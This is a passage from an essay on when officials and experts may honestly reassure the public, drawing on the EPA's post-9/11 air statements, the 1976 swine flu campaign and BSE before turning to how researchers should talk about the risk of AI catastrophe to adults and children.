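| PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) | 16 September | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 21 September | 4 October |

Even the results for asbestos were hard to interpret. The EPA judged outdoor air by a limit for deciding when children could return to a school after workers had removed asbestos. That limit was based on the contamination that laboratories used to find on their filters, so it was not based on health risk. For dust, the agency used a threshold of 1% asbestos, which was the smallest amount its microscope method could measure. Over a quarter of the dust samples it had analysed by 18 September exceeded that threshold.

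EPA officials told the inspectors that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults in the general public. It hadn't covered other pollutants, indoor air, short-term illness, children, old people or workers at the site. The EPA's press releases generally left out these limits, except the one about workers. A mother deciding whether to take her asthmatic son back to a dusty flat could easily have thought that Whitman's reassurance applied to him.

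Some warnings appeared in draft releases but not in the published versions. A draft for 13 September said that the EPA considered even low levels of asbestos hazardous in this situation, but the published version said that the public "should be very reassured by initial sampling". A draft of the next release warned that asbestos in dust could be a concern for people returning to offices near Water Street. An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality had that sentence removed and reassuring ones added. The published version described samples containing 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos as "slightly above" the 1% threshold.

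The White House adviser who headed the council defended its involvement on national security grounds, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports*. Whitman's chief of staff told the inspectors that officials had also considered the wish to reopen Wall Street. The inspectors couldn't find anyone at the EPA who considered the early press releases their own. The agency's head of communications said of the 16 September release, "I did not feel like it was my press release."

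The EPA replied that the inspectors had paid too much attention to press releases. Its officials had also spoken at public meetings and published their measurements online, and the inspectors found no evidence that the officials had tried to hide data. But few frightened residents could work out what a table of asbestos readings meant for them. Within three days of the attacks, EPA staff had prepared a website with advice on cleaning homes and avoiding asbestos, but it never went live.

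Some people applied the reassurance to places it didn't cover. A construction company working at the ruins thought it covered the site itself and questioned its safety adviser, who wanted the workers to wear respirators. He persuaded the company but found it hard to persuade the workers, who had other reasons for going without masks, including the rush to find survivors and the difficulty of talking through them. In preliminary results from one study, 78% of the rescue and recovery workers sampled had suffered lung ailments.

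The reassurance about outdoor air may have been roughly right for most residents. A draft EPA assessment found that the air was unlikely to harm the general public after the first few days, and independent experts generally agreed that asbestos outside the site had not significantly raised long-term risks. But Whitman couldn't have known this on 18 September. More than 100,000 people have since joined a federal health programme for responders and survivors, but that figure doesn't show how many illnesses the dust caused, or how many people would have avoided the dust after a better warning.

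In a March 2002 poll of 511 New York households, 70% of respondents didn't believe official claims that the air around the site was safe, though many newspapers had questioned those claims by then. Whitman could have said, "So far we have found little asbestos in outdoor air away from the site. We don't yet have results for dioxin, PCBs or fine particles. Please don't sweep up dust yourselves, and anyone working on the ruins should wear a respirator."

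### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Neither silence about danger nor automatic alarm would have been a good remedy for any of these mistakes. In early 1976, a flu virus normally found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Experts agreed that a new pandemic was possible, and their private estimates ranged from about 2% to 20%.

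The estimates became much more alarming as they moved up through the government. David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget office that there would be a major epidemic that autumn and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the next health secretary, records that more than 40 million people had the vaccine but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 cases in total. In an interview, *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), Harvey Fineberg said the case still mattered partly because it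 had damaged the credibility of public health officials.

Preparing for a pandemic may have been sensible even though none came. Suppose there was a 5% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, for an average toll of 5,000 deaths. Vaccinating all 200 million or so Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and if one in 20 was fatal, 100 people would have died. So the campaign could have been worthwhile even if the vaccine prevented only a small share of the flu deaths.

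Some experts preferred to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared somewhere else, which would have avoided the side effects if no pandemic came. Supporters of immediate vaccination answered that influenza might spread too quickly for people to be vaccinated and develop immunity in time. Officials could have told the public about this reasonable disagreement. Ford might have said, "A pandemic is possible but unlikely. We're making a vaccine now because that takes months, and we'll tell you what would lead us to use it."

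Mathews made the same mistake as Whitman by claiming more than the evidence supported at the time. Later events don't determine whether a claim was justified. Boschi could be right to call a large earthquake unlikely a week before one struck, and Mathews would still have exaggerated if a pandemic had come.

### How caveats disappear

In each of the three reassurances, somebody treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only if people would probably have found some by then if the danger were real. Suppose a scientist in 1990 thought there was a 10% chance that BSE could infect people. Suppose she also thought that even if it could, there was a 95% chance that no human cases would have appeared yet, because the disease takes years to develop. The lack of cases should have lowered her estimate only to about 9.5%. If she had instead put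 the chance of no cases at 5%, the lack of cases should have lowered her estimate to about 0.6%.

The EPA's missing results were even less informative, since the agency couldn't find pollutants it hadn't measured. At L'Aquila, De Bernardinis went further and treated the tremors, a weak warning sign, as good news.

Caveats also disappear as a statement passes from an expert to an adviser, a press officer, a minister and a reporter. If each of the five has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has a 33% chance of reaching the public. This can happen without anyone lying, because each person may think they are only shortening the message. British officials left out the condition that slaughterhouses had to remove the dangerous organs. New York officials left out which people and pollutants "safe" referred to. In the swine flu campaign, Mathews presented a possibility as a prediction.

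Speakers often have something to gain from one kind of message, and this affects what they cut. British ministers wanted people to keep buying beef, American officials wanted Wall Street to reopen, and Bertolaso wanted to calm a worried city. In 1976 officials had the opposite incentive, because they knew the public would blame them if they missed a chance to prevent a pandemic, and Ford was facing an election. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described their choice as one between neglecting public health and giving people an unneeded and possibly harmful treatment.

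Speakers can respond to such incentives without noticing. A minister who hopes beef is safe will probably ask more questions about an alarming study than about a comforting one. He may also rely on experts to object if he overstates how safe it is, while they assume someone else is checking his words.

### What these cases can't show

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often official reassurance fails. Suppose officials correctly say on 1,000 occasions that a disaster has only a 1% chance of happening. About ten disasters will follow, and reporters will examine those ten statements much more closely than the other 990. Physicists were right in 2008 when they said that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the world, and there was no long inquiry into how they reached that conclusion. Italian towns have also had many clusters of tremors that weren't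 followed by a major earthquake, and hardly anyone remembers what officials told them.

The same selection can hide careless reassurance. An official who promises safety without checking will often be right by luck, because most feared disasters don't happen. When he is, nobody publishes his drafts, and he may make the same promise more confidently next time. The well-known failures may therefore make reassurance look less accurate than it usually is, and unsupported reassurance look rarer than it is.

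The evidence that false reassurance destroys trust has similar limits. Even if ministers had been careful in 1996, British people might have lost some trust when they learned that their food could kill them. The swine flu campaign damaged trust too, so speaking out early doesn't guarantee that people will keep believing officials. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare honest and falsely reassuring statements about similar dangers, including dangers that never caused any harm.

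The cases are reliable evidence of what officials knew when they spoke. The inspectors could compare the EPA's drafts with its press releases, and the BSE Inquiry could compare expert advice with ministers' public claims. These comparisons are enough to show that the officials claimed more than they knew, even if such claims don't usually end in disaster.

### A danger with no precedent

The risk from AI is more like the risk from BSE than the risk from earthquakes. Seismologists can use centuries of records to estimate how often tremors lead to a larger earthquake. In 1990 nobody had any record of BSE in people, so experts reasoned from scrapie, which turned out to be a poor guide. People who reason about superhuman AI from earlier technologies, such as aircraft or nuclear power, face the same problem. They might learn something useful, but they can't check beforehand whether the comparison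 holds on the point that matters most.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about some versions of the danger. If a catastrophe would require AI systems far more capable than today's, we would expect none yet, whether or not the danger is real. The record does count against predictions that today's systems would cause one. Likewise, passing a safety test is good evidence only about dangers that the test could have detected. The EPA had a similar problem when it judged New York's air by a limit designed for schools.

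Similar incentives exist with AI. AI companies may gain customers and avoid regulation if people feel safe, and governments may want the investment. But people who warn about AI for a living have a stake in their message too, and their caveats can disappear just as easily. For example, "There is a 10% chance, if companies continue as they are" can become "AI will kill us all" in a headline.

Scientists could measure the New York air within weeks, and BSE appeared in people within about ten years. False reassurance about AI may never be exposed in this way. If experts wrongly reassure the public and everyone dies, nobody will be left to hold an inquiry, and if the danger passes, people may never find out how close they came to catastrophe. Journalists and legislators would have to compare public statements with the evidence behind them while the outcome was still unknown, which nobody did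 in time for beef, L'Aquila or the New York air.

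## When may experts reassure the public about AI?

The BSE Inquiry cleared British ministers of lying about beef because they had believed the risk was remote. Their reassurance was false, but it was a mistake, and more careful checking of the evidence can prevent such mistakes. An expert who privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but tells a worried mother that her children will be fine has no such defence. Her reassurance is insincere because she is withholding her own estimate of the risk.

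People who exaggerate the danger can be insincere or careless in the same ways.

| What the speaker believes | What the speaker tells the public | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | "Your children will be fine" | Insincere reassurance |
| Almost no risk, without having studied the subject | "Science has shown that AI is safe" | Claims evidence that doesn't exist |
| 0.5% risk, after long study | "I think a catastrophe is very unlikely, though others disagree" | Nothing, even if the estimate is mistaken |
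| 10% risk | "AI is going to kill us all" | Insincere alarm |
| 95% risk, after long study | "I expect AI to kill us all, though others disagree" | Nothing, even if the estimate is mistaken |

### Reasons for softening the truth

People often soften bad news out of kindness. When an 85-year-old woman asks her grandson, a safety researcher, whether AI will end the world, he may soften his answer so she can sleep. A public warning also reaches people with severe anxiety, and the speaker can't see who is listening. If 50 million people read a frightening post and one in a million had a breakdown because of it, 50 people would have breakdowns.

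Some experts hold back because they are unsure. A researcher who estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe may know that she could have written 3% or 25%, and may worry that a reporter will treat her guess as a measurement. Others fear that nobody will take them seriously. An adviser who expects a senator to stop listening at the word "extinction" may talk about cyberattacks instead. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that sensational voices had dominated an earlier debate about AI risk, using language that resembled religion or science fiction, and had made a backlash inevitable.

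These are good reasons to choose one's words and timing carefully, but they don't require anyone to say something false. The researcher can call her estimate a guess, and the grandson can talk about his work without bringing up extinction unless his grandmother asks.

### John's case against full openness

The philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest with the public. Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) explains John's reasoning in detail, then rejects it.

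John argues that people can learn from experts whose work they can't check only if they believe that claims which meet scientific standards deserve acceptance, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their public claims to meet those standards. Many people judge the institutions by a naive picture of science. They may think, for example, that a good scientist never defends a theory stubbornly, though new theories often need stubborn defenders until someone can gather the evidence. If they see how scientists actually work, they may reject sound results.

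In 2009, private emails between climate scientists became public just before a climate summit. One scientist had written about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". According to *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018), the emails looked bad, but closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud. John concluded that openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve.

John also argued that sincerity isn't always a virtue, since a spokesperson may properly report a scientific consensus that she personally doubts. As for honesty, he imagined a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep. Nobody will come if the shepherd shouts "one wolf", so he shouts that there is a pack. The villagers correctly believe that the sheep are in danger, and they come and save the flock. John called this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

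Even if John is right, his argument does little to justify calming people about AI. The shepherd's lie leaves the villagers with a true belief about the danger, whereas an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and says there is nothing to fear leaves her listeners with a belief she thinks is false. John himself rejected "wishful speaking", which means making poorly established claims for some other purpose, such as keeping people calm. He was also thinking of climate science, where experts could lead people towards an existing consensus. AI researchers have no such consensus on the risk of catastrophe.

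John's example gives more support to exaggeration, but it ends too early. The next time the shepherd shouts, the villagers may remember that they found fewer wolves than he claimed. Moore pointed out that well-leading works only if the speaker hides it and the audience already trusts him. Figdor added that John had no good reason to condemn wishful speaking while allowing well-leading, because both use people's beliefs as a means to an end.

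Moore's objection suggests testing a softened statement by asking whether the speaker could explain to her listeners what she is doing. A researcher can say, "I'm going to start with what we know, because the numbers frighten people," but not, "I'm telling you the risk is tiny so that you'll stay calm."

John's worry about misunderstanding remains, but Moore argues that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on journalists, legislators and campaigners who have learned about the subject. During the AIDS crisis, for example, the campaign group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how doctors ran them, and many patients trusted its judgement. Independent testers with access to unreleased AI models could do similar work for people who don't read safety reports.

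### What false comfort takes away

A woman who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% may save a little less, visit her parents more often or change her mind about having a third child. If an expert hides his estimate to spare her feelings, he makes part of those decisions for her, even if she would have changed nothing.

She also loses the chance to demand something better. Public fear is one of the few things that can make a legislature act against the wishes of rich companies. When a well-known scientist wrongly comforts ten million voters, he weakens the pressure for laws that would protect everyone, so he also harms people who never heard him speak, whereas a doctor who wrongly comforts a patient harms mostly that patient.

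False comfort can also make listeners trust the speaker less. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect someone is withholding information "for their own good". People who offer comfort often benefit from it, so an AI executive who says he is softening the truth out of kindness should ask himself whether he would still do it if it cost him money.

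### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts assume that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, one group read only a single figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

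The researchers then combined the results of all four experiments. The table gives the average change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who read no statement of uncertainty.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the people who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it more. The pattern was similar for disputed subjects such as immigration. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

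In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Again, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range did no measurable harm. Admitting uncertainty did not make people trust the source more in either study.

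Averages can hide disagreement about what a range signals. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so an institution that wanted only trust might do best by lying. The paper suggests teaching people that science is fallible rather than lying to them. Trust is useful only if it helps people tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and lying to gain trust makes that harder.

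These results support admitting uncertainty, but they don't apply straightforwardly to AI, because statisticians calculated the ranges from data and most were fairly narrow. A range as wide as "between 1% and 95%" might sound more like ignorance than care. An individual expert can still give her own range, such as "about 10%, and I could be persuaded of anything from 3% to 25%". On this evidence, she should lose less trust by doing so than by saying it is all very uncertain.

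### How doctors stopped hiding the truth

Doctors once routinely withheld frightening news. Aljubran (2010), in *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, describes a 1961 survey of 219 Chicago doctors, 90% of whom generally didn't tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, although Moore notes that they had no good evidence for this. The public was more in favor of telling patients, but in American polls between 1948 and 1962, only 60% to 64% said clearly that a doctor should tell a person that they have cancer.

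In the late 1970s, Dennis Novack and colleagues put the 1961 questions to doctors at an American university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. Aljubran gives several reasons for the change. The Nuremberg trials had exposed experiments on people who never consented, and patients had begun to demand rights, as women and consumers had. Treatments had also improved, which gave patients more choices to make and more reason to hope.

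The move toward telling patients the truth is incomplete. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* reports that Japanese doctors began to tell patients their diagnosis in the 1990s but often still concealed the prognosis if the disease was incurable. Some doctors also misjudge what patients want. In a survey described in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 94% of patients wanted to hear their prognosis whatever it was, but 21% of doctors thought their patients wanted to know only about curable illness.

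There is also little evidence that honesty crushes patients. In 2008 Alexi Wright and colleagues reported on 332 Americans with advanced cancer. Those who had discussed the end of life with a doctor were not significantly more depressed or worried than those who hadn't, and they received less aggressive treatment in their last week. Doctors may have chosen to talk to calmer patients, so the study can't prove that the conversations were harmless.

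Medicine gives good reason not to assume that other people can't bear the truth, but it is a poor guide to how a scientist should speak on television, because a doctor talks to one patient at a time. She can ask how much he wants to know, stop if he has heard enough and see him again next week. He also came to her for help and can refuse to hear a prognosis, while someone who sees an AI researcher's estimate in a headline never agreed to hear it. But one person's wish not to know is a poor reason to keep the estimate from everyone else, who may want to act on it.

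Doctors also have base rates, records of what happened to earlier patients with the same disease. Even so, they tend to be too hopeful. In a study of 468 dying patients that Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont published in 2000, doctors overestimated survival time by a factor of about five on average. AI researchers have no earlier catastrophes to count, so when they give an estimate, they also need to explain how they arrived at it.

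In one respect, AI companies have a stronger duty to be open than doctors do. A company that thinks its product might kill people is imposing that risk on them, whereas an oncologist didn't cause her patient's cancer. The company shouldn't also decide how much people may know about the risk.

### What AI insiders say in public

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused senior people at AI companies of softening the truth in this way. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate against the pressure of competition, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

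Several colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and a third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

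These statements are good evidence that some people building AI sincerely fear it. They are weaker evidence that executives hide that fear, because Coxon named no examples in the passage and nobody has published the private conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had always been transparent about AI's "unprecedented risks" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). To settle whether executives hide their fear, someone would have to compare their private messages with their public statements, as the inspectors compared the EPA's drafts with its press releases.

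The public statements of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show how hard it can be to tell softening a warning from wording it carefully. Ghaffary reports that he has given a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". He told CBS News that the risk is very low if companies build AI the right way and very high if they don't. That remark can be consistent with the 25% figure, but also with a much lower one. Suppose the risk is 1% if companies build AI the right way and 80% if they don't. The overall risk is about 25% if there is a 30% chance that they build it the wrong way, but only about 5% if that chance is 5%.

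In his statement to CBS, Amodei didn't say how likely companies are to build AI the wrong way, which is what a frightened viewer most needs to know. A viewer could reasonably conclude that he put the risk near zero or near certainty. He may have wanted to stress that people can still affect the outcome, which is true and worth saying, but he could have given his estimate of the risk as well.

Candour can also expose experts to criticism. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation itself. A researcher who admits to a 10% estimate invites the question of why she is still building the technology. That gives her a reason to soften her answer, but the question is fair, and the public can't ask it if she keeps the estimate to herself.

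Critics suspect AI companies of the opposite fault. They argue that warnings of doom advertise how powerful the products are and invite regulation that would protect the largest companies from competitors. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). That makes a financial motive unlikely, but neither that nor the size of his audience shows that his estimate of the danger is correct. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with the 6.1 million for a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. It also notes that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

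President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings and wrote that the industry's call for regulation was a "hoax", Abraham and Kalia reported for Reuters. Taken literally, that is a claim about the companies' motives. A company can have selfish reasons for seeking regulation and still be right about the danger, so the remark gives worried people no reason to feel safer. To reassure them, a president would need to explain why the researchers are wrong.

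Some researchers do offer reassurance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably spread through society slowly, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes and keep people in control. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* mentions other critics, who object that extinction scenarios rest on enormous assumptions about future systems' abilities. People who hold such views after studying the subject are being sincere when they reassure the public, and they would mislead it if they sounded more frightened than they are.

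Experts who reassure the public should still describe the disagreement accurately. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were "complete B.S." There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but someone who heard only that phrase wouldn't learn that Hinton and Bengio both disagree with him.

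### Courage and exaggeration

Nate Soares thinks fear of sounding extreme has distorted the debate. In MIRI's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could begin wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

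Soares also thought that timid language arouses suspicion. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. He believed politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask mainly for annual safety reports. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

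His main evidence was the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalled that of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. This suggests that serious people will listen to blunt warnings. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and the essay was partly an appeal for preorders, so the praise is weak evidence of how the public would react.

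Soares said that by cowardice he meant what people say, not their tone. A researcher can therefore be gentle and still give her real estimate. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong, he also criticised the argument that people should pay attention even if the chance of disaster is really small. PauseAI's argument about a 1% risk has this form, and it is sound if the speaker presents 1% as a minimum. But a speaker who believes the risk is 30% is softening her view if she lets her audience think she believes it is 1%.

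The same standard applies to warnings. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, so he is sincere when he says he expects disaster. A campaigner who puts it at 10% would mislead people if she repeated his words to win more votes. She could honestly say that a 10% chance of killing everyone is intolerable.

### What honest reassurance can contain

Health agencies have had to learn how to address frightened people during epidemics. The World Health Organization's 2017 guideline *Communicating Risk in Public Health Emergencies* tells authorities to state uncertainties explicitly and explain what they do and don't yet know. In its crisis communication manual, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks officials to be first, right and credible, and to express empathy, promote action and show respect. It also warns them against reassuring people too much.

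Peter Sandman, an American adviser on risk communication who often wrote with the psychiatrist Jody Lanard, made "don't over-reassure" one of his main rules. He thought that people who are unsure whether to worry tend to lean towards whichever side the speaker neglects, so insistent reassurance makes them more suspicious. He therefore suggested putting the good news in a subordinate clause, as in "Although I think a catastrophe is unlikely, the risk is far too high." He also told officials not to try to eliminate fear. His advice rests more on long experience than on experiments.

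Sandman also advised officials to err on the alarming side, because people forgive them more easily for overestimating a danger than for underestimating it. This is consistent with honesty if it means being open about how bad things could get, but officials who give a higher estimate than they believe are making the same mistake as the shepherd boy who cried wolf.

Most of this guidance assumes a health agency that can announce new findings every day until the emergency ends. No such agency exists for AI, and the risk may never end, but an individual expert can still follow much of the advice. In this invented example, Tom, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, has just given a talk at a school. Elena asks him whether her two young children are going to be all right.

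Tom could say, "Of course they are. This is science fiction, and nobody serious believes it." Elena would sleep well that night. But Tom believes something quite different, and if she later read Hubinger's estimate, she would have good reason to distrust whatever he said next.

He could also say, "Nobody can predict the future, and a lot of very clever people are working on safety." Both claims are true, but he would know that Elena would probably conclude he wasn't very worried. If he doesn't want to give his view, he can tell her so, because that wouldn't leave her with a false belief.

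An honest answer takes longer. Tom might first ask whether she wants to hear his estimate, which gives her some of the choice that a patient has. If she does, he could say:

"I think your children will probably grow up. But I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about one in ten, which is far too high. That estimate is a judgement based on how quickly these systems are improving and how poorly we understand them, and I could be persuaded of anything from 3% to 25%. Some researchers I respect say it's under 1%, and others are much more worried than I am. People are working on ways to test and control these systems, but I don't think we've done enough yet. The state senate votes on a safety bill next month, and a short letter to your senator would be worth sending. You don't have to think about this every day. If it keeps you awake, a therapist can help you with the worry, even if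 neither of you can say how big the danger is."

This answer may upset Elena more than the other two, but she can use it. She knows what Tom thinks, why he thinks it, and that he may be wrong. She also has something to do, which many warnings leave out. Fortune carried a complaint by the reporter Emily Forlini that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do about it.

Tom's safest reassurance is that distress can ease, because this doesn't depend on his estimate. If Elena's chest tightens while they talk, he could suggest an exercise that Jenny Matthews described to CBS News: naming five things she can see, four she can feel, three she can hear, two she can smell and one she can taste. New or severe chest pain would need a doctor instead.

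Tom should avoid comforting comparisons that don't fit his estimate, such as saying that the risk is like that of driving, which people accept every day. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is only about 1%, a tenth of his estimate. If Elena emails him the same question every evening, he doesn't have to keep answering it. He can tell her kindly that his view hasn't changed and that asking again will probably help her for only an hour.

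### When the listener is a child

Suppose Elena's six-year-old son asks her that night whether robots are going to kill everyone. He can't vote, he doesn't understand what 10% means, and he depends on her to feel safe. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to start by asking what a child has already heard about frightening news. He may have seen a film, or he may really be asking whether she will look after him.

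She can leave out a lot without lying. She might say, "Some people worry that very clever computers could be dangerous one day, and lots of grown-ups are working to keep them safe. It isn't happening tonight, and it isn't your job to fix it. I'll look after you." She shouldn't promise that nothing bad will ever happen, because she can't know that. A child that young can't judge whether it's fair of her not to tell him the number, but she can ask herself whether he would think it was fair at 16, when he learned what she had known.

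Some evidence comes from families in a much worse position. In 2004, Ulrika Kreicbergs and colleagues published a survey of Swedish parents who had lost a child to cancer. None of the 147 parents who had talked with their child about death regretted it, while 69 of the 258 who hadn't talked about it regretted not doing so. The survey measured the parents' regret, not the children's distress, and the parents who talked may have been those whose children wanted to. Their children were also dying, whereas Elena's son will probably grow up.

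A teenager needs a fuller answer. A girl of 15 can easily find Hubinger's estimate on her phone, and if her mother has told her that nobody serious is worried, she will stop asking her mother about it. She may also base decisions on the answer, such as whether to bother with her exams. Elena can tell her what Tom said, including that he thinks she will probably grow up, and that she will need her exams if she does.
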